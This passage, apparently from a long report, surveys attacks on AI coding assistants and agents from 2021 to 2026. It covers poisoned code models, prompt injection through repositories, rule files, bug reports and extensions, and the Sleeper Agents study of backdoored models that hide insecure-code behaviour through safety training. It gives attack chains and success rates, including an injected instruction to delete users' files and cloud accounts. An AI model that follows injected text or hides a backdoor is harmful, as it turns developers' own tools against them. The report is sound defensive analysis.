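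The 40 percent figure applies only to situations that Pearce and colleagues chose because mistakes were likely, so ordinary Copilot code should have had a lower rate of these particular flaws. But they checked each program for only one kind of weakness, and many had others. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, reports that a later study by Fu and colleagues found security issues in 24.5 percent of the JavaScript snippets by Copilot that it examined in real GitHub projects. The review describes newer versions of Copilot as improved but still prone to insecure code.

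Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 149 papers on AI and code and tested six recent models, which still produced insecure patterns. They also warned that repeatedly asking a model to refine its code can add vulnerabilities. All of this work predates the leading models of late 2026, so these percentages are not current rates.

The bad habits Pearce found call for a different response from the attack Schuster tested. Anyone can measure a habit by giving the model a fixed set of tasks, and its developer can try to train the habit away. A model with a targeted backdoor could pass the same tests, because the testers would have to include the project or condition the attacker had chosen. Habits, though, affect every user and need no attacker. It can be hard to tell from a single bad line whether a habit or a backdoor produced it, since two of the three projects in Schuster's tests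 already misused encryption before any poisoning.

### Do developers notice?

Neither problem does any harm if programmers reject the bad suggestions. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied whether they do. They first surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, 95 percent of whom had used AI coding tools. About half trusted the suggestions of completion tools often or always, but only 12 percent said the same of tools that write whole blocks of code from a description. Of those who answered a follow-up question about poisoning attacks, 92 percent were unfamiliar with them.

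Then Oh and colleagues brought in 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' experience, and split them into three groups of ten, each with four security specialists. One group had a completion tool, another had a tool that wrote blocks of code on request, as ChatGPT does, and the third had no AI tool. All the developers were asked to write code to encrypt social security numbers, retrieve records from a university database and look up the network address of a website. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools and did not tell the participants.

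The table shows the share of each group whose finished code had a given flaw. The figures in parentheses are the share who got the flaw by accepting a poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | Tool that writes blocks | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Unsafe database query | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
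| Unsafe system command | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The tool that writes blocks of code did the most damage, although survey respondents had said they trusted such tools less. Its users tended to skim the code, check that it worked and submit it. The completion group was partly protected by luck, because most of its members started by searching the web for an example, and pasting in a complete example did not trigger the tool's suggestions.

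On the database task, nine of the ten developers without an AI tool also wrote an unsafe query, so the poisoned model replaced the developers' own mistakes with the attacker's but hardly changed the total. The groups differed much more on the encryption task, but they were so small that each developer accounts for ten percentage points or more of a group's result.

Expertise did not reliably help. Two of the four security specialists with the block-writing tool accepted every poisoned suggestion. Another specialist, in the completion group, had already chosen a safe encryption mode but accepted the tool's suggestion of the weak mode while fixing an unrelated error. One developer rejected some of the bad code because he doubted it would run, and said he would gladly use suggestions from a tool he knew to be reliable. Such caution will presumably fade as the tools improve.

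Oh and colleagues designed the tasks to include poisoned suggestions, so they measured how people respond to bad advice, not how often they would encounter it. No coworker reviewed the participants' code afterwards, as one often would at a company. Even so, the results suggest that programmers can't be relied on to catch poisoned suggestions.

### Prompt injection gets its name

Poisoning changes what a model learns, but in 2022 several people noticed that they could also mislead an unpoisoned model through its input text alone. The security company Preamble privately reported the problem to OpenAI on May 3, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), published that September. By then, Riley Goodside had publicly posted examples. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to do something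 else, and GPT-3 followed the instruction.

On September 12, a day after Goodside's post, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the trick "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, comparing it to SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A badly written site builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor has typed, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Sites can prevent this by sending the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats it as a command.

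Willison wanted the same separation of instructions from input for language models, but he soon learned that one OpenAI model already took the two separately and was still vulnerable. Adding a second model as a guard did not look promising either, because the malicious text could include instructions for the guard. Four days after naming the problem, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. In April 2023 he added that separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the existing design of language models.

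In 2022, attackers could steal little through prompt injection, and the attacker was usually the person typing the prompt. When a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3, strangers made it post nonsense and a mock threat against the president. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* concedes that the flaw was not yet a critical threat to customers, because the models were so limited and had no connection to outside systems.

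*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could give a model instructions without prompting it directly, by placing them in material the model would read while working for someone else. The paper called this indirect prompt injection. The researchers tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page a user had open. Hidden instructions on the page made the chatbot ask for the user's name and then urge the user to follow a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. In a mock email assistant the researchers built, a malicious message made the model forward that message to the user's contacts.

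Greshake and colleagues also tried the attack on Copilot. They put their text in a comment inside a software package, where it could influence Copilot's suggestions while a developer had the package open. This worked, but it was "very sensitive to context" and much weaker inside larger applications. GitHub had not published how Copilot chose which code to show the model, so the researchers could not say how practical the attack was.

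As they pointed out, an attacker whose package a developer imports can already run code on her machine, so injection gave him little extra power. Its advantage was that automated tests would not detect it, and someone would have to read the comment to find it. Attackers gained much more from the same weakness in 2025 and 2026, when agents could act on what they read.

### A backdoor that survived safety training

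Schuster's team had asked whether an attacker could introduce a hidden behaviour into a model. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic examined in *Sleeper Agents* whether a developer's usual safety training would remove such behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt indicated one year, representing the training period, and to insert vulnerabilities when it indicated the following year, representing the time after release.

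They then applied three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it on people's ratings of its answers. Adversarial training involves searching for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and training the model not to respond badly to them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), none of these methods removed the backdoor, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better. According to the review, this is probably because safety training does little to change the mechanism that responds to the trigger. If the trigger hardly ever appears during this training, the model keeps writing good code and there is almost nothing to correct.

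The obvious objection to the experiment is that the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves. *AI Deception* (2025) notes that such backdoors were still a research tool and that nobody had observed them in real systems. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that planting the behaviour made the experiment a controlled test, since the researchers knew exactly what safety training should have removed. It adds that if safety training fails even against a known behaviour, it has less chance against deception that arises by itself.

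The reply is right about the controlled test, but the further argument is weaker. Hubinger and colleagues built their models to misbehave only under a particular condition. A bad tendency that nobody planted might show up more often in training, where ordinary methods could correct it. This objection applies much less to the threat of a deliberate backdoor, because an attacker would also plant the behaviour. The experiment does not show how an outsider would get it into a commercial model, since the researchers controlled the training.

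Later work has also made the result look less bleak. Researchers at Anthropic found that a simple test of a model's internal activity could predict when such a model was about to misbehave, with a score above 99 percent on a scale where guessing gives 50. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal activity instead of its input, that was better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown. It also reports on a scanner designed to work out the trigger from the model, which detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner did less well on backdoors that produce insecure code, where the output varies, and found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. These methods need access to the model's internals, which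 customers of a commercial provider don't normally have.

### One suggestion at a time

None of these studies documents a real attack on programmers through a completion tool. Poisoning a commercial model was probably difficult, and even a successful attack would have had limited effects because a person had to accept each suggestion. In the Copilot preview that Pearce tested, the editor showed the highest-ranked suggestion, or a longer list on request, and inserted nothing until the user chose a suggestion.

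Judging by Oh's results, the developer would often have chosen badly. Having to choose protected her more by limiting what the tool could do than by filtering out bad code. A manipulated completion tool could suggest text where she was working, but it could not search her machine for passwords, run a command or publish a package. If she accepted an insecure line, it still had to get past any tests and reviewers and reach customers before an attacker could find and exploit it in the finished product. That could take months, and someone might fix the flaw in the meantime.

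Agents made most of those steps unnecessary, and some developers were also accepting code without checking it. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it, often without thoroughly reviewing the result.

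## 2025 and 2026: instructions hidden in repositories

When Greshake's team hid text in a software package in 2023, the text could at most change a line of code that Copilot suggested. By 2025, a coding agent that read the same kind of text could open a terminal, where developers type commands, and immediately run an attacker's commands on the developer's own machine.

Three things have to go wrong for this to happen. The agent has to read text that the attacker wrote. The model has to treat that text as an instruction and request a tool call that carries it out. Then the harness has to run the call without a sandbox, filter or developer stopping it. Suppose the developer with the invoice bug has just added a package that formats dates, and its README contains an attacker's instruction. When she asks the agent to fix the year, it reads the README and runs the attacker's command, which she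 could easily miss among the forty commands it runs that afternoon.

As in 2022, the model can follow hidden instructions because it receives the developer's request and the stranger's text in one stream. In their 2026 article, Liu and colleagues expect safety filters to remain fragile until models can separate the two kinds of text structurally. Almost any text can carry an instruction. In the editor Windsurf, even a file name could carry one, because the harness copied file names into the model's input.

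### Files that agents are meant to obey

A model that never followed instructions in material it had only been asked to read would be safe from hidden comments in source code, but project instruction files would still be dangerous. Teams use these text files, often named AGENTS.md or kept in a folder of rules for a particular editor, to tell agents how to work, such as which tests to run before a commit. The harness usually loads them when a session starts, and the agent is supposed to follow them. If an attacker has written part of such a file, the model can correctly recognize the text as an instruction without knowing that it came from the wrong person, because the wording need not reveal who wrote it.

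These files pose little risk to a team that writes its own and reviews every change, but many developers copy them from strangers. One public collection of rules for Cursor had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub when Liu's team used it in their experiments. Developers also download "skills", packaged instructions for particular tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public registries and found critical security problems in 13.4 percent of them. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91 percent combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

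### 314 tests on Cursor and Copilot

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents obey a tampered rule file. The test system, AIShellJack, contains 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The techniques include listing a machine's settings, creating user accounts and searching for stored passwords. For each test, the system put one instruction into a rule file, loaded the file into the editor with a matching open-source project, and asked the agent to tidy up the code. It gave the agent up to three minutes to respond and recorded the commands the agent ran.

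The five projects were small, between 1,400 and 10,000 lines, and covered TypeScript, Python, C++ and JavaScript. The researchers used the mid-2025 versions of Cursor and of Copilot in VS Code, and they set both products to run commands without asking anyone. When Cursor chose the model automatically, the agent ran the malicious command in 67 to 84 percent of tests, depending on the project. On one of the projects, the researchers also compared products and models:

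| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen automatically | 83% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% or 77% (the paper gives both) | 41% |

In the 2026 article by the same team, the attacks succeeded at least 41 percent of the time with every combination of language, product and model. The article stresses this consistency, but the rate was twice as high for some combinations as for others. The product made more difference than the model. With Claude, the attacks succeeded 17 percentage points less often in Copilot than in Cursor, and with Gemini the gap was more than 30 points. The attacks succeeded more often with Gemini than with Claude in Cursor, but less often in Copilot, so the rates depend on more than the model. The researchers couldn't see the products' internal logs, so they couldn't say what Copilot did differently. They also ran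 each test only once.

AIShellJack counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that sufficiently resembled the intended one, even if the command failed. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and agreed with the automatic count 99 percent of the time, but found that only about 90 percent of the successful attacks had done everything intended. Counting only those attacks would lower the highest success rate from 84 percent to roughly 75 percent.

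The rates for some kinds of attack are based on few instructions. The highest, 93 percent for gaining initial access, comes from three instructions tried on five projects. The lowest, 56 percent, was for sending data out of the machine, arguably what a thief cares about most, and comes from nine instructions. The 68 percent rate for getting at passwords and keys is more reliable because it comes from 39 instructions.

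In a further experiment with 20 of the instructions, the attack worked between 15 and 19 times out of 20 whatever the developer asked for, even when her request had nothing to do with the rule file. The attacker's wording had a much larger effect, and two of four alternative wordings reduced the count to 0 and 1. This rules out the possibility that the agents were running such commands anyway in the course of normal work.

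The researchers had switched off all requests for approval, a choice Liu and colleagues defend by saying that many developers do the same. They also tried an attack that doesn't need a command to run unapproved, in which the injected text asked the agent to write the harmful step into the project's own code, where it would run the next time the developer started the program. The code contained the harmful step in 88 percent of 314 tests on one project. A developer who read the change could still have caught it, although Oh's experiment with poisoned suggestions gives little reason to count on that.

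The study measured only whether an agent follows the instructions in a malicious file after loading it, not how many developers load such a file. The injected instructions were also plainly worded and undisguised, so a determined attacker might have succeeded more often against the same versions.

### Settings that start programs

A project also contains settings for the editor and the agent, and some of these settings name programs to start. Editors had allowed this for years, on the assumption that a person would be changing the settings. Ari Marzouk, a security researcher, spent six months testing what happens when an agent can change them too, and published the results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with other programming tools built in.) The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 flaws, 24 of them listed in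 CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* lists ten affected products, including Copilot, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, and reports that every tool Marzouk tested was vulnerable.

Marzouk's attacks began with injected text that misled the model. The agent then did something that the harness allowed without asking for approval, usually editing a file inside the project. Finally, an ordinary feature of the editor acted on the edited file, for example by starting a program that the settings now pointed to or by leaking data in a request to an outside address. No single step looks wrong, because an agent needs to edit project files to be useful and an editor has to follow its settings. Marzouk told The Hacker News that the makers of AI editors "effectively ignore the base software" when they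 think about threats, because its features had been there for years and seemed safe.

Some of the same attack chains worked on every product he tested, partly because the products are similar underneath the agent. Cursor, for example, is built on VS Code. This is the kind of monoculture Geer had in mind. It is in the editor rather than the model, so a company that switched from one model family to another would have kept the flaw.

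Vendors responded differently. Several products received CVE entries for particular attacks, while Anthropic dealt with the findings on Claude Code by adding a security warning. A warning leaves the decision to the user, which is reasonable if she can tell whether a project is safe, but she usually can't with a large repository from a stranger.

An attacker could exploit Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, without misleading the model. Amazon Q can use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A project may include a file that lists such tools, and Amazon Q started whatever the file listed. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* showed that a developer who opened a malicious repository could give an attacker her access to her company's cloud account. The tools ran with her settings and keys, so the attacker needed no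 password.

*CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, states that the attack requires the user to trust the project when the editor asks. The Hacker News (2026) reported Wiz's objection that Amazon Q never asked separately about the programs it was about to start. Both statements are accurate, and the disagreement is over what a user agrees to by clicking "trust". Many people would take it to mean that they want to work on the project, not that its author may run programs under their name. Amazon effectively conceded this point in its fix, which makes Amazon Q flag an unfamiliar tool and let the developer reject it before it starts.

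Wiz reported the flaw on April 20, 2026, Amazon had a fix on May 12, and the details became public in late June. Nobody is known to have exploited it. The flaw affected Amazon's extensions for VS Code, JetBrains, Eclipse and Visual Studio because all four included the faulty component. It was quick to repair because the component updates itself unless a company's network blocks the update.

A flaw like this is an ordinary bug that the tool's maker can fix, whereas nobody can yet fix prompt injection. But the same kind of bug keeps returning. The Hacker News lists similar ones in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, and OpenAI's Codex also used to start tools from a project's configuration without asking. Liu and colleagues describe a Claude Code flaw in which the harmful code ran before the developer saw the trust dialog.

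Repairs can fall short, as they did in Amazon's editor Kiro. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responded to a series of reports from the security blog Embrace The Red. In most cases, AWS described the conditions an attack required, such as an open chat session, and added a confirmation step for the commands involved. It added this step to Kiro in August 2025, but only for users who had chosen supervised mode. Ten months later, GCVE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) recorded another flaw in Kiro that again let injected instructions make the agent write to files the editor acts on automatically. AWS fixed that flaw too.

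### Bug reports and pull requests from strangers

Anyone can submit text to a public software project, either by filing an issue (a bug report or feature request) or by proposing a change. For decades, the worst outcome was wasted time for the maintainers, but that changed when teams began having agents read the issues.

Some of these agents work without a developer present. In late 2025, the security company Aikido described a group of flaws it called PromptPwnd, in which an automated build service passes issues or pull requests to an agent that sorts, labels or answers them. If the agent also has tools that can change the repository or read its secret keys, a stranger's issue can lead the agent to use those tools. The finding concerned pipelines that their owners had set up insecurely, though Rein Daelman of Aikido made the broader claim to The Hacker News that any repository using AI for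 such jobs was at risk. Unlike in most other attacks from this period, the attacker can choose when the attack happens, because filing the issue starts the agent.

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports a related problem in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and running builds. An outsider hides text in a pull request, and a developer asks an agent to help her review it. The hidden text can then make the agent fetch sensitive data with her permissions, which may cover projects the outsider cannot see. Stricter permission checks would not help much, because the developer is allowed to read that data.

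Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, published the best-known case of this kind in June 2026 and named it "agentjacking". It involves Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running programs. A website that uses Sentry sends reports from its visitors' browsers, so the key for sending them has to be in the page's code, where anyone can find it. An attacker can use the key to send a fake report that contains instructions. When a developer asks her agent to fix the errors in Sentry, the agent fetches the report over MCP and may run the attacker's code.

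Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains that the fake advice looks identical to Sentry's own. In controlled tests, the attack worked 85 percent of the time on agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and it worked even when the agents had been told to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with a usable key, which would let an attacker send them a false report. Only some will have connected an agent to Sentry, and only some of those will let it run commands freely. Tenet observed more than 100 agents acting on the injected errors.

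Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3 and published six days later. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text instead of making a fundamental change. The filter will do little against an attacker who writes something else. But Sentry's claim has some merit, because its customers need to receive reports from strangers' browsers and it can't know which reports are genuine. It could presumably do more to mark the contents as unverified, though Tenet's tests suggest that agents would often ignore the label.

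Sources disagree about whose flaw this is. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, describes an architectural flaw in Sentry. Tenet Security places the limitation in the models themselves and concludes that the attack can now be stopped only while the agent is running, which is Tenet's own line of business. Despite its new name, agentjacking is indirect prompt injection, which Greshake's team described in 2023, through a channel that developers previously had no reason to distrust.

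Other connected services have had the same problem. In versions of Cursor before 2.0, a web page with hidden instructions could lead the agent to run commands without approval. Liu and colleagues also describe an attack through a single unread message in a chat channel that the agent had been asked to summarise. In Antigravity, Google's AI editor, researchers used a web page to make Gemini collect a user's passwords and send them out through the editor's built-in browser. In each case the developer had good reason to trust the service, but the service did not guarantee that text written there by strangers was safe.

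### A file in the Downloads folder

On October 22, 2026, the security company Forever Security reported a real attack attempt in *Markdown Is the New Executable*. An AGENTS.md file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer contained instructions for any coding agent working there to install a malicious package from the main public registry for JavaScript. Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran, and the registry has since removed the package.

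The agent found the file because someone had started the agent in the Downloads folder. About half of Forever's customers had started a coding agent there, and the company's monitoring had recorded more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions in that folder, according to VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*. A developer might do this to sort files she has just received. She has no project open and no repository to be suspicious of, but the harness still looks for instructions in the folder and finds some.

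Forever then tested the method. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 percent of attempts, and Claude Code complied in about half of the attempts in a separate test. Because the tests were separate, the figures don't show that Claude Code is safer. The company also showed that visiting a web page can place such a file in the folder. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) points out that the company could not determine whether the customer's file had arrived that way. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the file was real and the route is plausible, but not that a real attack used that route.

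Forever Security argues that nobody can simply patch this, because the agents are doing what their makers built them to do. The argument seems too strong for this route. A harness could ignore instruction files in a downloads folder, or ask before following one that the user has never seen, much as Amazon Q now asks about unfamiliar tools. The argument is better for instruction files in general. If a harness asked about every one, developers would soon approve them without reading, and if it ignored them all, teams would lose a feature they rely on.

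### Newer models and a score of zero

AIShellJack tested products from mid-2025, so its percentages are a poor guide to the models that developers use now. Providers publish much lower attack success rates. According to Security Arsenal's *Prompt Injection Hijacks Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic reported a 0.00 percent success rate for prompt injection against Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. In this mode, a classifier approves most actions instead of the user. In August 2026, Embrace The Red published an attack on the same combination that worked 60 to 80 percent of the time and only required the user to ask for a summary of a web page.

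Both figures may well be correct, although Security Arsenal presents them as a direct contradiction. An evaluation measures the attacks that its designers thought of. A researcher who publishes a successful attack has usually discarded many that failed, and the 60 to 80 percent is the success rate of the one he kept. Neither figure is the chance that an average malicious page will succeed. The 60 to 80 percent is more informative for estimating the risk from a capable attacker, who can also buy the product and keep trying until something works.

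In the summer of 2026, researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN got Claude Code to run malicious commands from a repository that looked clean, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another attack demonstrated that summer, which worked on Claude Code with three Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The injected text was spread across a library's ordinary source code, so the attack needed no instruction file, settings file or connected service. Both products were running in automatic modes with their standard configuration.

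In AI Now's scenario, the developer asks the agent to check whether the library is safe. The request is sensible, but it exposes her to attack because the agent has to read a stranger's code to inspect it, including any instructions hidden in it. Running the agent on a separate machine with no passwords on it would limit the damage, but these tools are attractive because people can use them where they already work.

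### How many developers one text can reach

The same weakness has turned up in agents running models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it has persisted through several generations of models. Most of the flaws in the old monoculture debate were specific to one platform, so a worm written for Windows did nothing on a Mac. An injection in plain English may work on any agent that reads it, and AI Now used a single attack against two companies' products. Using several model families therefore gives less protection against injection than running several operating systems gave against worms. It may still give some, because success rates in AIShellJack varied widely between products, and a text that takes over one agent may fail on another.

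Agents also weaken a defence that Schneier pointed to in 2010, the differences in configuration between nominally identical computers. A fixed malicious program often fails on an unusual machine. In one AIShellJack test, an agent looking for cloud keys started by searching the entire disk, then narrowed its search to the folders where users keep their files. The attacker had only described what he wanted, and the agent worked out how to get it on that machine.

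But a weakness shared by many agents won't necessarily harm all their users at once. The share of developers harmed by a given text is the share whose agents read it, times the share of those agents that follow it, times the share of those cases in which nothing stops the action. Nearly all the published percentages measure the second factor. AIShellJack fixed the other two at 100 percent by loading the malicious file and turning off approvals, and Forever's figure of over 90 percent for Codex also assumes the agent is already in the wrong folder.

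The first factor is probably small for most texts. On a given day, only a few people open a particular repository, review a particular pull request or start an agent in Downloads. The automated pipelines in the PromptPwnd case are an exception, but only for the projects that run them. As an illustration, if 1 percent of a product's users had their agent read a text before somebody removed it, half of those agents obeyed, and half of the resulting actions went through, one user in 400 would be affected. For Cursor alone, which had more than a million users by 2025, that would be about 2,500 developers.

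That is far from the whole profession, and the attacks would be spread over days or weeks, giving defenders time to notice. The damage would depend mostly on who the 2,500 are. Most would lose some passwords and their employers' source code. But if one of them could publish a package as widely used as XZ Utils, the attacker could reach far more people through that package than through the original text, including people who have never used a coding agent.

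## July 2025 to October 2026: attacks through extensions, plugins and updates

An attacker who hides text in a repository has to wait until a developer points an agent at it. Changing the agent's own software, or an extension running beside it, involves no such wait, because the editors of everyone who installed it fetch the change automatically. Raphael Silva of the security company Aikido, quoted by The Hacker News, pointed out that every popular extension marketplace turns on automatic updates by default, and that none reviews or holds back a new version before editors install it. Automatic updates are on by default for a good reason, since most developers never update anything by hand and would otherwise keep running old versions with known flaws.

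Four attacks and one flaw that researchers found, all within sixteen months, give some idea of what can spread through AI coding agents in code editors and how fast.

### A destructive instruction in Amazon Q Developer

In July 2025, AWS released version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code. The extension had nearly a million installs, and the release contained an instruction to the agent written by an outsider. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* reports that the instruction was to delete the user's files, then the storage, servers and user accounts the user could reach in Amazon's cloud.

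The attacker got in through the service that AWS used to build the extension. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), that service's configuration included a GitHub token (a key that lets a program act on a repository) whose permissions were too broad. The attacker used the token to commit the change to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included it.

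This was prompt injection delivered by the product itself. The agent could already find and delete each kind of file or server, and it already had the user's access, so the attacker didn't need to write a program to do this. Avoiding strangers' repositories wouldn't have protected a developer, because the instruction came through Amazon's own product.

The attack failed because a syntax error kept the code from running. AWS found no changes to any customer's systems. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that he knew the code wouldn't work and had wanted to expose how poorly Amazon protected the tool. That may be true, or it may be an excuse for the failure. His intent matters little in judging AWS's defences, because they didn't stop the release.

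Version 1.84.0 came out on July 17 and was available for days. Outside researchers warned AWS that someone might be able to change the code without approval, and AWS then found the commit. It revoked the token, removed the code, withdrew the release and published version 1.85.0. A spokesperson described updating as "an added precaution", but AWS told customers in its bulletin to stop using every copy of 1.84.0, including other people's modified versions, because these still contained the malicious code.

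### Malware that used the victim's own agent

A month later, attackers used the agents that developers had already installed. They targeted Nx, a tool for building large JavaScript projects. Nx had more than four million downloads a week. The attackers exploited a flaw in the automation that handled pull requests to the Nx repository and stole the token that the project used to publish its packages. On August 26, 2025, they released malicious versions of Nx and several related packages, which stayed on npm, the main JavaScript registry, for about four hours.

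The malware ran as soon as someone installed a package. It collected login keys, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, and posted them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also checked whether the machine had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. If so, it started the agent with approvals switched off and asked it to look for files likely to hold secrets. The results were uneven, partly because some agents refused.

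The attackers needed no flaw in any of these agents, because a program running under a developer's account can start anything the developer can, including the coding agent. Using the agent gave them the flexibility already seen in the AIShellJack tests, since it could work out where a particular developer keeps files. These attacks may also be harder for security software to detect, because a well-known program searching a developer's files in response to a plain English prompt looks much like normal use.

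Some victims never chose to install the new version but got it by opening their editor during those four hours. They used Nx Console, an extension from the Nx project that at the time downloaded the latest Nx package on startup to check the version number.

The package took one evening to fix. Users noticed and reported the malicious packages, npm removed them, and the maintainers revoked their publishing tokens. GitHub took down the public repositories of stolen data the next morning, but they had been online for hours and contained more than 2,000 keys, tokens and passwords that worked or had once worked. Over the following days, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

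### Eighteen minutes on Microsoft's marketplace

Nine months later, attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console itself. The extension had about 2.2 million installs by then, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). The malicious version, 18.95.0, was on Microsoft's marketplace from 12:30 to 12:48 UTC on May 18, 2026.

The attackers belonged to a criminal group called TeamPCP. A week earlier, the group had tampered with TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages, and stolen credentials from people who installed it. It used the credentials of one of them, a developer at Nx, to publish the extension. The Hacker News describes this as a cycle in which the group breaks into a trusted tool, steals credentials from developers who use it, and uses those credentials to break into the next tool.

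The usual signs of trustworthiness would not have warned anybody. The malicious version had the marketplace's verified-publisher badge because it came from the real publisher's account. Hartman points out that the badge is evidence that the account is legitimate, but not that its owner made this particular release. Some of the group's other malicious packages had valid certificates of where and how they had been built, because the group had hijacked the real build process. Another 42 displayed forged certificates.

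The extension looked and worked as usual, but when it started, it fetched a hidden program that searched the machine for passwords and keys, including those in the password manager 1Password, GitHub and AWS accounts, and the settings of Claude Code. According to Nir Zadok of OX Security, the attackers disguised this step as a routine setup task for MCP. The disguise was sensible because developers who use agents now see such tasks all the time.

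One of the machines that updated during those 18 minutes belonged to a GitHub employee. The attackers used what they found on it to move through GitHub's internal build systems and copy about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories. GitHub confirmed the cause within days. Alexis Wales, its chief information security officer, said the company had no evidence of harm to customer information stored outside those repositories, such as in customers' own repositories, but that some of the internal repositories contained excerpts from support conversations. GitHub replaced its critical secrets. The clean-up also included cancelling about 61,000 npm access tokens that allowed changes to packages without a second login check.

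It is less clear how many people received the extension. VibeCodeHQ, a small blog, reports that the Nx team first estimated 28 installs and later raised that to 6,000 or more. The blog also puts the window at 11 minutes instead of 18, so its figures may be unreliable. If 6,000 is about right, the malicious version reached fewer than three in every thousand installs. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's source code, was among the recipients.

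Sources also disagree about which attack affected the other victims. Hartman lists OpenAI, Mistral AI and Grafana Labs as companies whose developers received the extension, while The Hacker News attributes their losses to the earlier TanStack attack. In both accounts, the group got something from OpenAI and Mistral AI, which train language models, but neither source reports any change to a model.

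On May 19, in the same week as the Nx Console attack, the same group released 639 malicious versions of 323 npm packages and tampered with an official Microsoft package for Python that had about 417,000 downloads a month. The npm malware also added itself to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code so that it would start again later. As in Marzouk's IDEsaster findings, the attack relied on a settings file that starts programs, so a developer who deleted the bad package could still have an infected editor.

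### A check that four agents lacked

Instead of relying on a publisher's identity, a marketplace can approve one version of the code and accept no other. Marketplaces for agent plugins, which add abilities to the agent, do this by "pinning". After someone reviews a plugin, the marketplace records an identifier for that exact version of its code. Later changes by the plugin's owner should then have no effect until someone approves them.

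On September 17, 2026, three researchers at Air Security disclosed a flaw in this arrangement and named it Plugin4Shell. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents requested the reviewed snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would report that it had installed the approved version. The user didn't have to click on anything. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all had the flaw, and the missing check takes one line of code.

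Anthropic released a fix in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI released one in Codex 0.146.0. As of September 21, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product, so people who keep using it in the meantime remain vulnerable.

Constantin calls these the four most widely used coding agents, so most developers were running software with this flaw. Any single attacker could have reached far fewer people, because a plugin's owner could substitute code only for those who had installed that plugin. Plugin owners are usually honest, but the Nx cases show that an honest owner can lose control of an account, and pinning was supposed to protect users when that happened.

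The companies behind the four products appear to have made similar mistakes independently, like the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment who worked separately and forgot the same special case. They had not all copied one faulty component, since Gemini CLI failed in a somewhat different way from the other three. A company that had given half its developers Claude Code and the other half Codex as a precaution would have had the flaw in both halves, whichever model each tool was running.

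### A tampered Claude Code extension at Cursor

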